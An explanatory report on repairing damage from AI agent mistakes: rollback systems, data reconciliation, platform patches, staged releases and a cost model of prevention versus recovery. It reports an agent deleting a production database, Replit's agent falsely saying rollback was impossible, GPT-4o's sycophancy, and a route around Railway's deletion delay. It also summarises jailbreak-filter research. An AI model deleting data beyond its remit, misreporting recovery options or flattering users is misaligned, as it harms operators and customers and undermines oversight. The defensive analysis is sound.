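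*Intrusion recovery for database-backed web applications* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2011) extended the idea to websites with a system called Warp. Warp keeps old versions of database rows, so it can roll back one user's data without changing anyone else's. It also records what users type and click, and replays it on the repaired pages in a copy of the browser.

Warp was tested on a wiki with 100 users. In the case closest to an ordinary agent error, an administrator gave a user access by mistake.

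| Cause of the damage | Page visits re-run | Original processing time | Repair time | Users who had to resolve a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access granted by mistake | 13 of 1,000 | 177 seconds | 11 seconds | 1 |
| Malicious script stored in a page | 14 of 1,007 | 179 seconds | 17 seconds | 0 |
| Malicious script sent through a link | 14 of 1,011 | 180 seconds | 18 seconds | 0 |
| Malicious database command | 22 of 1,005 | 178 seconds | 30 seconds | 0 |
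| Users logged in to the attacker's account | 1,005 of 1,005 | 175 seconds | 1,645 seconds | 0 |
| Users tricked into clicking a hidden page | 1,011 of 1,011 | 174 seconds | 1,752 seconds | 3 |

Warp repaired the damage in all six cases. It was fast when it could isolate the affected visits, but in the last two cases it had to re-run everything and took nine to ten times as long as the original work. Chandra and colleagues attribute part of the slowness to their unoptimised prototype. In normal operation, Warp reduced the number of pages the server could handle by 24% to 27% and stored 2 to 3.2 GB a day under constant full load.

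How much of a user's work survives a rollback depends on how the attacker changed the page. When a malicious script added text to a page, Warp preserved the edits of all eight affected users. When the script overwrote the whole page, all eight had a conflict to resolve because their edits no longer fitted the restored text.

Re-running work is riskier when an AI agent did it. If a billing program read prices that an agent had corrupted, the operator can correct the prices and run the program again. But if another agent read those prices, it might act quite differently when re-run, even in parts of the task that the prices did not affect. It would be safer to re-run the ordinary programs and have a person review what the other agent did.

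### A reconciliation procedure

Few companies will have a system like Retro or Warp running when an agent damages their data. They have to rebuild the missing history from other records, as PocketOS's founder did by hand. A more systematic version has six steps:

1. Choose a cut-off time. Staff reconcile everything between the backup and the cut-off, and the restored system handles new activity after it.
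2. Gather independent records of that period from payment processors, mail servers and business partners.
3. Match the records using stable identifiers, such as booking numbers. Names and amounts are weaker evidence, because two customers can share a name or pay the same price.
4. Classify each difference. An event is missing if the independent records agree that it happened but the restored system has no trace of it. It is a duplicate if it happened twice and should have happened once. It is conflicting if the independent records disagree.
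5. Repair each difference according to its class.
6. Log every correction with the old value, the new value, the evidence and the name of whoever approved it, so that someone can reverse a wrong one.

Suppose an agent deletes a car rental firm's bookings at 3 p.m., and engineers restore the database to its state at midnight. The firm plans to reopen at 5 p.m. and uses that time as the cut-off. Its payment processor lists 120 payments made since midnight, none of which are in the restored database.

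Before reopening, the engineers have to fix the counter that assigns booking numbers. The restore has also reset it, so new customers would receive numbers that already appear in the confirmation emails of customers whose bookings were lost. The engineers can avoid this by moving the counter well past the highest number in those emails.

Staff then match the payments to the surviving confirmation emails by booking number.

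| Class | Payments | Evidence | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | 110 | Each payment matches one booking email | Recreate the booking with its original number |
| Duplicate | 4 | Each is a second payment for one of those 110 bookings | Confirm that it is an error, then refund it |
| Conflicting | 6 | The payment exists, but no email confirms a booking | Hold the payment and ask the customer |

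The 110 missing bookings are simple enough for a program to recreate. It should write them directly to the database, since the normal booking page could charge and email the customers again.

The four apparent duplicates need to be checked. Two equal payments a minute apart are probably an error, but a customer may have paid a deposit in the morning and the balance in the afternoon.

The six unmatched payments could have several causes. The system may have failed after taking the money but before sending the email, or a customer may have been paying an old invoice. Refunding all six automatically would be a mistake, because some of these customers may be expecting a car.

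When the work is finished, every payment should be matched to a recreated booking, a refund or an open question, and the three totals should add up to 120. Staff should download the payment list again the next day in case some payments appeared late.

Payment records show only some of the differences. A customer who cancelled at 10 a.m. has an active booking again, and one who reserved a car without paying is not on the payment list. Staff also need to look for refunds, cancellation emails and confirmations with no payment. Scheduled programs should stay off until this is done. Otherwise, a reminder program could resend this morning's reminders because the restored records mark them as unsent.

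The emails are independent evidence only if the agent could not have written them. If it sent the confirmations, it could have confirmed a booking that never existed, so staff would need another source, such as the customer.

### Who decides, and who needs to know

Software can handle the clear cases, but people have to settle the conflicts. Retro pauses for the administrator's input. Warp continues the repair and saves the conflict for the user whose work is affected. When that user next logs in, Warp shows the original page, the repaired page and the action it could not repeat, and the user chooses what to do.

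The person who did the work usually knows best what they meant, so Warp's approach makes sense for an edited document. It works less well if the person doesn't log in for a month or stands to gain from the answer. A rental firm could let customers confirm their own dates but have an employee approve refunds. The agent that caused the damage can help collect evidence but should not decide. Replit's agent, for instance, wrongly told its user that a rollback was impossible. Until someone decides, the operator should keep both versions.

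Some people also need an explanation of what changed. Brown and Patterson expected users to accept changes to their mailboxes if the system explained the changes, just as people already accepted virus filters that replaced a message with a notice. Similarly, if a repair changes the output of a command that a user ran earlier, Retro emails the user the differences.

In the rental example, most of the 110 customers need no message because their bookings again match their emails. The firm should tell the four who paid twice about their refunds and ask the six with unmatched payments a question they can answer easily. It should also contact anyone affected by decisions based on the wrong records, such as a customer whom staff turned away at the counter.

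If private data leaked, Warp's records can help identify whose data an attacker reached. Those people need to know quickly, since they may have to change a password or watch for fraud.

### Repairing the agent's memory

An agent's memory can also conflict with the corrected records. After the repair, the rental firm's agent might still remember that a customer has no booking and give the car to someone else. Rolling its memory back to midnight would remove the error but also erase anything useful the agent had learned since.

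Ding and colleagues argue that every action should carry a link to the memories that justified it. An operator who finds a false memory can then list the actions that relied on it and reconcile those too. For example, if the agent told a customer that no booking existed, the firm would know to send a correction.

The operator also has to find any summaries that repeat the false memory. The survey describes a design by Zhao and colleagues that withdraws everything derived from a bad record and restores only what passes a check. The design requires a history of which memories came from which, and agents often lose that history when they condense old notes.

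Users may not be able to help much, because they often don't know what an agent has stored. The survey cites an audit of 2,050 memory entries, which found that the system had created 96% of them without the user's authorisation.

Little research addresses this problem. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any form of rollback, and those include systems that undo half-finished tasks or outside effects as well as those that correct stored facts. Ding and colleagues found none that reported how often recovery from corruption succeeded or what resources it required. An operator who cannot trace a false memory may therefore have to clear the agent's memory and restart it from the reconciled database, losing any preferences and habits the agent had learned.

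## Patching the path that allowed the failure

Restoring data does not remove the fault that damaged it. If PocketOS had recovered its database and left the same token in the same file, another agent could have deleted the database again the next day.

Every copy of an agent shares the same faults, so a fault in an agent can cause more repeat failures than one person's slip. Suppose a model misreads one kind of cleanup request once in 10,000 tasks. A company that gives it 50 such tasks a day would wait 200 days, on average, for the first mistake. Across 20,000 such companies, the model would make the mistake about 100 times a day. Each company could add its own safeguard, but the model's developer could correct the fault for all of them.

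Restoring a system can also bring back an old fault. A server image saved last week contains last week's software, instructions and credentials, so engineers have to reapply any later patches before they reconnect the agent. In Brown and Patterson's email system, repair came before replay for the same reason.

### Five kinds of fix

| Fix | Likely time | Reach | What it corrects | What it can break |
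|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off a tool or feature | Minutes, if a switch exists | Every agent that uses the tool | Any misuse of that tool | Legitimate work that needs it |
| Change instructions or filters | Hours | Every agent that runs with them | Mistakes the new wording or filter covers | Harmless requests that look similar |
| Return to an earlier model version | About a day | Every product that uses the model | Faults that the update introduced | Improvements in the same update |
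| Change a platform's interface | Days | Every caller, including people and scripts | One dangerous operation | Programs that rely on the old behaviour |
| Retrain the model | Weeks or longer | Everyone who adopts the new version | The tendency behind the mistake | Other abilities, perhaps unnoticed |

The times are approximate. The middle three are based on what OpenAI and Railway did in the cases below, and the other two are estimates. An operator will often need more than one of these fixes. For example, it might switch off a deletion tool within minutes, then switch it back on once the platform has added a delay to deletions.

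A switch has to exist before the emergency. In *The Rollback Is the Product*, a blogger's review of how companies release software, paddo (2026) points out that adding one during an outage requires the kind of release that engineers are trying to avoid.

Quick changes can also cause new outages, because settings often get less review than code. In November 2025, engineers at the internet company Cloudflare changed a database's permissions, which made a query return duplicate rows. The resulting file was too big for the program that read it, so the program crashed, causing an outage that lasted nearly six hours.

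### Railway's change to its interface

Within days of the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour delay on dashboard deletions to deletions made through its API. It also began delaying the deletion of backups.

The delay protects against a confused agent, a thief with a stolen token and a person who picks the wrong volume, and Railway doesn't have to recognise which of them sent the request. Abdelwahab describes the general approach as making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast.

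The change may inconvenience some legitimate callers. Abdelwahab notes that deployment scripts had relied on the interface to carry out each command immediately. A script that deletes a test volume to free up space might now wait two days for that space. A customer who must erase personal data promptly has the same problem. Railway could offer such customers a way to skip the delay, but an agent might find and use it too.

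Abdelwahab's claim that this issue can no longer happen is true only of the path the agent took. A token with account scope still grants the same broad authority. An agent can also avoid the delay by connecting to the database directly and deleting every row, because this leaves the volume in place. Railway's Guardrails setting lets administrators block certain actions by ordinary members, but at the time of the post it covered only two actions, both of which expose a service to the public internet.

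A customer can check the patch by repeating the original request on a disposable volume, confirming that Railway schedules the deletion instead of performing it immediately, and then cancelling the deletion. The test should also cover similar requests, such as deleting the whole project.

### Filters built from a few examples

Some faults lie in how a model responds to text, and no change to an interface will remove them. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, studied how quickly a developer could block a new jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give harmful information it would normally withhold. Their method had three steps:

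1. The developer collects at least one successful example of each type of jailbreak.
2. A language model writes 1,000 variations on each type, using the same trick to ask for different harmful things.
3. The developer trains a filter on the variations and on harmless prompts. The filter then checks each prompt before the main model receives it.

The researchers tested six types of jailbreak on three models. Given one example of each type, the best filter cut the success rate of new jailbreaks of the same types by an average of 99.6%. The reduction was 93.6% against altered versions, such as requests in Morse code when the filter's examples had used only other codes. The filter refused slightly more harmless prompts than before. A filter that looked for fixed text patterns also did well on familiar jailbreaks, but its effectiveness dropped much more on altered ones.

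Fixed patterns are also weak against agents. A rule that blocked the text "volumeDelete" would have stopped the PocketOS request, but it would not have stopped an agent that decided to delete the whole project instead.

Peng and colleagues assumed that someone would notice each successful jailbreak afterwards, and they tested harmful answers, not tool calls. More recent systems apply similar ideas to agents. For example, Xiao and colleagues' AIR writes a new rule after an incident. An operator has to test a new filter on variations that weren't used to build it to learn how well it will work on the next incident.

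### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
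| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable and, late that night, changes the system prompt, the model's standing instructions |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins returning to the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

Changing the instructions reduced the harm while engineers prepared the slower rollback. They spread the rollback over a day to keep the service stable and avoid creating new problems. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, so a fault in its default model could affect a great many people.

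The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that rewarded the model for responses that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

Before the launch, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. The company released the update because of those results and later called this the wrong decision.

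On 2 May, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and treat faults such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was people's impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even minor ones. OpenAI made these promises within days of the rollback, so they do not show whether the new process works better.

Returning to the earlier version could not retract advice the model had already given. If a faulty update had made an agent issue wrong refunds, the company would still have to find and correct them. An operator that rents its model can return to the previous version only if the provider keeps it available.

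### Releasing a change to a few users first

Gradual release limits how many people a bad change can reach. Engineers send a small share of traffic to the new version and the rest to the old one, then compare the two over the same period. If the new version does no worse, they increase its share. Otherwise, they send everyone back to the old one.

Companies release changes at different speeds. According to paddo, the hosting company Vercel gives a change to 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users, with six hours at each stage. Amazon starts with a single machine and takes most of a week to reach everywhere. Stripe released changes to its payment software 5,978 times in a year and automatically reversed 1,100 of them, or 18%. It has not revealed how many reversals were false alarms.

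Rare mistakes can get through a staged rollout. Suppose a company's agents perform 100,000 tasks a day, and a new version deletes the wrong record once in 10,000 tasks. On Vercel's schedule, the 5% stage covers 1,250 tasks, so the company has only a 12% chance of seeing a wrong deletion at that stage. The new version has a 37% chance of reaching half of all users before its first wrong deletion. To have a 95% chance of seeing one at the 5% stage, the company would have to stay there for about six days.

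Longer testing will not help if engineers measure the wrong thing. OpenAI first tested its GPT-4o update on a small group, but it measured whether users liked the responses, and people often like flattery. Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Code. In a postmortem that paddo quotes, it traced weeks of complaints to three changes: less reasoning, a bug that discarded the model's earlier thinking, and an instruction to be less wordy, which made the model's code worse. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks without finding a problem. It has since promised broader tests, longer trial periods and gradual releases for changes that might make the model less capable.

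Gradual release also depends on being able to return to the old version. If the new version deletes a database column that the old version reads, going back will cause errors. Engineers can avoid this by adding the replacement column first and keeping the old one until they are sure they won't need it.

### Do agents' changes cause more incidents?

Agents now start many software releases. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said in June 2026 that agents triggered more than half of the company's roughly six million daily deployments, up from less than 3% six months earlier. The total includes previews, which let developers see a change before customers do, so the agents' share of changes to live services may be quite different.

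Some evidence suggests that incidents have risen as well. In a June 2026 survey of 200 engineering leaders by the monitoring company New Relic, 78% reported more production incidents that they could trace to AI-generated code. Yet 94% rated such code better than human-written code at the time of review. Faros AI analysed activity data from 22,000 developers and found that the number of changes merged without any review had risen by 31.3%.

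As paddo notes, neither source follows individual changes from review to failure, so neither can show that AI-written code caused the increase. Incidents could also rise because companies are releasing more code. If a company doubles its releases and the same share of them fail, it will have twice as many incidents. A better study would compare the failure rates of agent-written and human-written changes of similar size and risk.

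### Reported flaws waiting for a fix

There is better data on how long it takes to patch security flaws in ordinary software. AI found the flaws described here but did not cause them, so they illustrate the limits of patching rather than agents' mistakes.

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude models to find flaws in widely used software. It keeps a public ledger of flaws it has reported or plans to report to the maintainers of open-source programs. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 7,349 entries in the ledger on 2 November.

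| Status | Entries |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the ledger had gained 4,613 entries since early September, but only 15 of the fixes were new.

These figures probably understate the number of fixes. On its own dashboard for the same date, Anthropic (2026) counts 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported, about 12%. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had noticed a similar mismatch in September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that neither count includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. Even by the higher count, most reported flaws had no known patch,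 and Anthropic cautions that a published patch may not be widely installed.

People's time is the main constraint. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws that Claude models had found. Anthropic sends some reports to maintainers without this review, so the maintainers have to check them. Poireault writes that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, examined 34 reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

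A company can patch software faster when it controls that software. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) covers a cleanup of Anthropic's own systems. Similarly, an operator can quickly change its agent's instructions, but may have to wait for a maintainer to fix a shared tool.

### The rushed PHP fixes

An unpatched bug can become urgent to fix, as happened with PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Researchers noticed the bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). In August 2026, the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to develop a working attack. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that the fix took about ten weeks of secret preparation, changed around 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code.

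Details leaked shortly before the planned release, and PHP's developers published the fixes early, on 21 October. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days earlier. Website operators then spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether they had installed it.

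The secrecy still seems to have helped. Whittaker says it gave the largest hosting companies time to protect their servers, and reports no initial wave of mass break-ins. But many smaller sites remained unpatched at the end of October.

The October release also left flaws unfixed. Two days later, someone publicly disclosed another serious PHP flaw, and the update expected to fix it came about four weeks after that (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). On 19 November, PHP patched seven critical flaws, including one left over from an incomplete October fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). An operator who has switched off an agent's tool in an emergency should therefore leave it off until someone has tested the permanent fix, including against variations on the original failure.

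## Recovery compared with prevention alone

An operator that relies on prevention alone tries to stop every bad action and has no plan for repairing the damage from those it misses. Advocates of recovery expect some bad actions to get through, and would put part of their effort into repair. Patching is a form of prevention, because it stops the same failure from happening again. Backups and undo windows would be a waste of money if an operator could patch every fault before it did harm.

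### The case for fast repair

The engineering case for recovery is older than AI agents. Brown and Patterson argued in *Embracing Failure* (2001) that operators of internet services should treat hardware, software and human failures as inevitable, and called their approach recovery-oriented computing. The next year, Patterson, Brown and colleagues complained in *Recovery Oriented Computing* that computers still crashed so often "that people become violent", even though computers had become about 10,000 times faster since 1982.

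The usual formula for availability, the share of time that a service works, shows why repair matters:

A = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

MTTF is the mean time to failure, and MTTR is the mean time to repair. A service that runs for an average of 1,000 hours and then takes ten hours to repair has an availability of 99.0%. Halving the repair time gives 1,000/1,005, and doubling the time between failures gives 2,000/2,010. Both are 99.5%, and the two improvements are always equal because doubling the top and bottom of the first fraction produces the second.

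Repair time is also easier to measure than time to failure. Fox notes in *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing* that manufacturers quoted a mean time to failure of 120 years for disks, which few customers could check, while anyone can time a repair that takes hours. For agents, too, recovery is easier to test than reliability. To show with 95% confidence that an agent makes fewer than one mistake in 10,000 tasks, a tester needs about 30,000 tasks without a mistake. Showing with the same confidence that a restore works at least 90% of the time takes 29 successful restores in a row.

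Fox also cites two surveys, one of the telephone network and one of internet services, in which operator error caused more than half of outages. Better hardware would not have prevented those outages. An agent that does an operator's job can make the same kinds of mistake.

Frequent short failures may be easier on users than a rare long one. In April 2002, eBay had a 280-minute outage. Fox points out that a six-minute outage every week would have produced about the same availability over a year, but probably no headlines. This argument applies only to harm that grows the longer a failure lasts. Halving the repair time doesn't reduce the number of failures, and an agent that leaks a customer's medical records does most of the damage at once.

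According to the project page *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)*, operators can also use repairs on false alarms if the repairs are quick and cause little disruption. A company whose detector raises 1,000 false alarms a day could pause an agent for a few seconds each time, but it could not restore a database 1,000 times a day.

### Judging a result instead of a proposal

Patil and colleagues argue that people can judge what an agent has done more easily than what it proposes to do. If an agent writes a 200-line script to rename 5,000 photos, many people who would miss a fault in the script would notice wrong dates in the new names. The researchers therefore suggest letting the agent act, having a person check the outcome, and undoing anything that is wrong.

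For actions that can't be undone, they propose restricting the agent so that it can only make mistakes its user can tolerate. For example, a user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not give the agent access to a bank account. They also acknowledge that supporting undo can require a lot of storage, because the system may have to keep several versions of its data.

The main evidence offered for this claim is that code is hard to understand, so the claim is most convincing for scripts and commands. It is less convincing for email, since a draft is as easy to read as a sent message. Results can also be hard to judge. For example, a person could look through a price list of 100,000 items without noticing that an agent had changed 50 of them.

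Cordon holds back an agent's changes and messages until the end of a task, so a person can inspect them before they take effect. Chen and colleagues designed it this way partly because it can be difficult or impossible to recover from an action that has already reached the outside world.

### Harm that a restore cannot repair

The case for prevention starts with harm that a rollback cannot undo, such as a leaked secret or physical damage. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) compares a bank's AI model, whose failure might cause an unneeded fraud alert, with a control system at a power or water utility, whose failure might cut off the supply. Engineers could reload the control system's old settings in minutes, but that would not help someone whose medical equipment had already lost power.

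Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to displace human workers gradually, which would leave people fewer chances to intervene or reverse course. AI itself depends on electricity and telecommunications, so if a utility's recovery plan required an AI service, a blackout could disable both the plant and the means of repairing it.

Some failures harm outsiders, as Claude's false murder tip would have harmed Philadelphia detectives if they had followed it. An operator that counts only its own losses will spend too little on preventing such failures.

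Attacks can also be harder to recover from than accidents, because an attacker may deliberately look for backups that an accident would destroy only by chance. An operator that has recovered from nine accidents out of ten may recover from a much smaller share of attacks. Researchers who favour recovery accept that it can fail, so Candea, Brown and colleagues (2004) recommend several lines of defence in *Recovery-oriented computing*.

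An undo button may also make people careless. Fox describes the same effect as a benefit, because operators can try unusual solutions and trainees can learn from mistakes without lasting consequences. He is right as long as undo covers everything they do. But a user who has learned to let an agent edit files freely may be just as relaxed about a shell command that the undo button doesn't cover.

### Putting prevention and recovery in one formula

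A simple model can compare these arguments. The expected loss from an agent's work is

n p (1 − g) [r c + (1 − r) D] + n a

where

- n is the number of actions
- p is the share of actions that are wrong
- g is the share of wrong actions that checks block
- r is the share of the remaining wrong actions that the operator can repair
- c is the cost of a repair
- D is the loss when a repair is impossible
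- a is the cost of checking one action.

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions and get one in 10,000 wrong, for a total of ten mistakes. A repair costs $2,000, and an unrepaired mistake costs $50,000. Without prevention or recovery, the company expects to lose $500,000.

In a hypothetical company, an AI agent would make ten mistakes, each costing $50,000 if left unrepaired or $2,000 if repaired. If checks cost nothing and block 90% of the mistakes, one gets through and the company loses $50,000. If the company instead repairs 90% of the mistakes, it pays for nine repairs and one unrepaired loss, or $68,000. With both, it expects to lose $6,800, because it can repair most of the mistakes that the checks miss.

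| Approach | Free checks | Checks at 50 cents an action | Checks at 50 cents, and no mistake can be repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Block 90% | $50,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Repair 90% | $68,000 | $68,000 | $500,000 |
| Both | $6,800 | $56,800 | $100,000 |

If someone who costs $60 an hour spends 30 seconds checking each action, each check costs 50 cents. At that price, recovery alone is cheaper than blocking alone. Adding checks to recovery still saves $11,200, but that margin is small. Without recovery, a company could spend up to $4.50 checking each action before the checks cost more than they saved. If it can repair 90% of mistakes, the limit falls to about 61 cents, so good recovery is a reason to check fewer actions.

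In the last column, r is zero because the agent's credential also gives access to the backups, so each mistake destroys them along with the data. The company that relies on recovery alone now loses $500,000 instead of $68,000. The company with both measures loses $100,000, because its checks still work. Separate backup credentials would prevent both increases and cost very little.

A low average cost can also come with a high risk of a single ruinous loss. Over the 100,000 actions, the chance of at least one unrepaired mistake is 63% with either blocking or recovery alone, and just under 10% with both. A company that could not survive a $50,000 loss should therefore want both, even if checking raises its average cost.

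The figures for both measures assume that mistakes that get past the checks are as easy to repair as the others, which is probably too optimistic. A filter may stop an obvious mass deletion but miss a slow corruption that nobody notices until the good backups have expired. If the company could repair only half of the mistakes that got through, its loss with free checks would be $26,000 instead of $6,800.

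The model also gives a rough way to assess the worry about carelessness. In this example, people would have to cause more than seven times as many mistakes to cancel the benefit of recovery, which seems unlikely for actions that can be repaired. For other actions, recovery has no benefit, so even a small increase in mistakes would raise the expected loss.

Limiting the blast radius helps in every case because it reduces D. If the company split its customers among ten databases with separate credentials and the loss from one mistake fell to $5,000, recovery alone would leave an expected loss of $23,000. Even if no mistake could be repaired, the loss would be $50,000 instead of $500,000.

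### Approval fatigue

Many operators prevent mistakes by asking a person to approve risky actions. Approval fatigue sets in when someone has seen so many harmless requests that they stop reading them carefully.

In Waghmare and Sufi's replay of recorded runs, requiring a person to approve every write would have interrupted harmless runs about 1.6 times each. If one run in 10,000 contained a harmful request, a reviewer would see roughly 16,000 harmless requests for every harmful one. At ten seconds each, approving the harmless ones would take about 44 hours. The replay could not measure how closely reviewers would read the requests.

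Two cases show how people cope with repeated approvals. Grigorev had turned off permission requests before he lost the DataTalks.Club database, and Sufi made most of the new tool ratings by approving an AI model's suggestions in batches. Neither case shows how often people approve something they should have rejected.

In the model, fatigue lowers g while a stays the same. If tired reviewers caught 45% of mistakes instead of 90%, the company would expect to lose $87,400 with both measures. Dropping the checks and relying on recovery alone would reduce the expected loss to $68,000. When the company can repair 90% of mistakes, a 50-cent check is worthwhile only if it catches more than about 74% of them.

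Asking reviewers for approval less often would probably help more than telling them to concentrate. If only one action in 20 needed approval, a reviewer could spend ten minutes on each of those in the time it would take to spend 30 seconds on every action. A system that delays the effects of an agent's actions can also ask for approval once for the whole task, so the reviewer sees how the steps fit together.

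### How often recovery works

The 90% repair rate in the example is an assumption, and there is little research from which to estimate a real rate. In their survey of agents with lasting memory, Ding and colleagues call rollback "the rarest capability". The research they surveyed focuses more on storing and retrieving information than on governing or recovering it, although the survey is not exhaustive.

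Benchmarks that score only an agent's answers are part of the problem, because they give developers no reason to measure recovery. Ding and colleagues propose a pilot protocol that instead scores how a system changes its stored information and whether it meets its obligations to recover.

Results for other kinds of failure suggest that operators should not assume a high recovery rate. In UndoBench, for example, small models recovered from a lost acknowledgement in fewer than half of the pairs.

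In the example, each additional percentage point of r saves $4,800 for a company that relies on recovery alone. If it could repair only 70% of mistakes, it would expect to lose $164,000, compared with the $100,000 cost of blocking with 50-cent checks. Recovery is cheaper than blocking only if r is above about 83%, and an operator that hasn't practised its restores doesn't know whether its own rate is that high.

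### Matching the measure to the action

The formula can also help an operator choose measures for a particular kind of action. Let L be the average loss from one wrong action after any attempt at repair, so L = r c + (1 − r) D. A check pays for itself if

a < p × g × L

The table applies this to Waghmare and Sufi's classes, with one mistake in 10,000 actions and checks that catch 90% of mistakes. The losses are illustrative.

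| Class | Loss per mistake | Most a check is worth | Suitable measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, restorable | $20 | 0.2 cents | Save a copy, let the agent act and notify the user |
| R2, compensable | $200 | 1.8 cents | Automatic checks and a spending limit |
| R3, hard to recover | $5,000 | 45 cents | A brief human check and a repair plan agreed with the provider |
| R4, irreversible | $50,000 | $4.50 | Hold the action until the task is finished, then ask a person |

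Requiring human approval for every R1 action would cost far more than it saved, because even a ten-second review costs about 17 cents. For R4, a person could spend more than four minutes reviewing each action before the review cost more than it saved. Narrow credentials make sense for every class because they cost almost nothing per action once they are in place.

Actions in the same class can cause different losses. A typo in a public post can't be undone, but it might do only $5 of harm, which would justify only the cheapest automatic check. The chance of a mistake also depends on circumstances. If an agent has just read a web page that an attacker may have written, one in 100 of its next actions might be harmful instead of one in 10,000. A check on an R2 action would then be worth $1.80, enough to pay for nearly two minutes of a person's time.

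The operator should include outsiders' losses in L. If an action could cause harm that nobody can put a reasonable figure on, such as a death, the formula doesn't apply, and the operator should prevent the agent from taking that action.

### The argument about society as a whole

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) want a similar shift towards recovery in how society handles the risks of AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they favour a broad portfolio of defences centred on resilience, which they consider the most neglected part.

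Narayanan and Kapoor make the case for resilience in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define resilience as a system's capacity to deal with harm, and include preparations such as early warning systems. The main alternative they criticise is nonproliferation, or restricting who can obtain powerful AI. They object that it creates a single point of failure, because a society that relied on it would be poorly prepared if someone leaked a powerful model.

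The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* uses computer security as a precedent. Internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and defenders responded with automated testing, better patching and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting access to computers. The paper acknowledges that the transition was painful. It also argues that governments have underinvested in resilience because it requires many agencies and organisations to work together.

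The dispute over nonproliferation is only partly the same as the one about agents, because nonproliferation limits who can have AI, while an operator's checks limit what one agent can do. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer control at the lowest possible level, so they would probably count an operator's narrow credentials as part of resilience.

The forecasting group AI Futures Project replied to the earlier essay with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group accepts that better defences can work against some risks, but not against misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend. It argues that there is no defence if the attacker's and the defender's systems are both misaligned. It also doubts that spreading AI widely would help governments respond to a crisis, and asks whether a government could tighten sanctions on terrorists more easily with a few large banks or with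 thousands of cryptocurrencies.

In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, Krueger (2026) argues that AI is more likely than not to cause human extinction unless the world changes course. He thinks extinction would make other efforts at resilience meaningless, and that countries should ban the development of more powerful systems.

Extinction is the most extreme irreparable loss, so a substantial risk of it would justify a great deal of prevention. Most recovery work, such as backing up a database, does not make extinction more likely, so the risk is no reason to avoid that work. The two sides disagree about policies that could reduce one risk and increase another. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously support open model releases but acknowledge that such releases could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Both sides support transparency requirements,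 incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

The AI Futures Project's point about shared misalignment also applies to an ordinary company. If the same model runs the agent, reviews its actions and decides what to restore, one fault in the model could make all three fail. The company could avoid this by using ordinary code for the restore and putting a person in charge of it.
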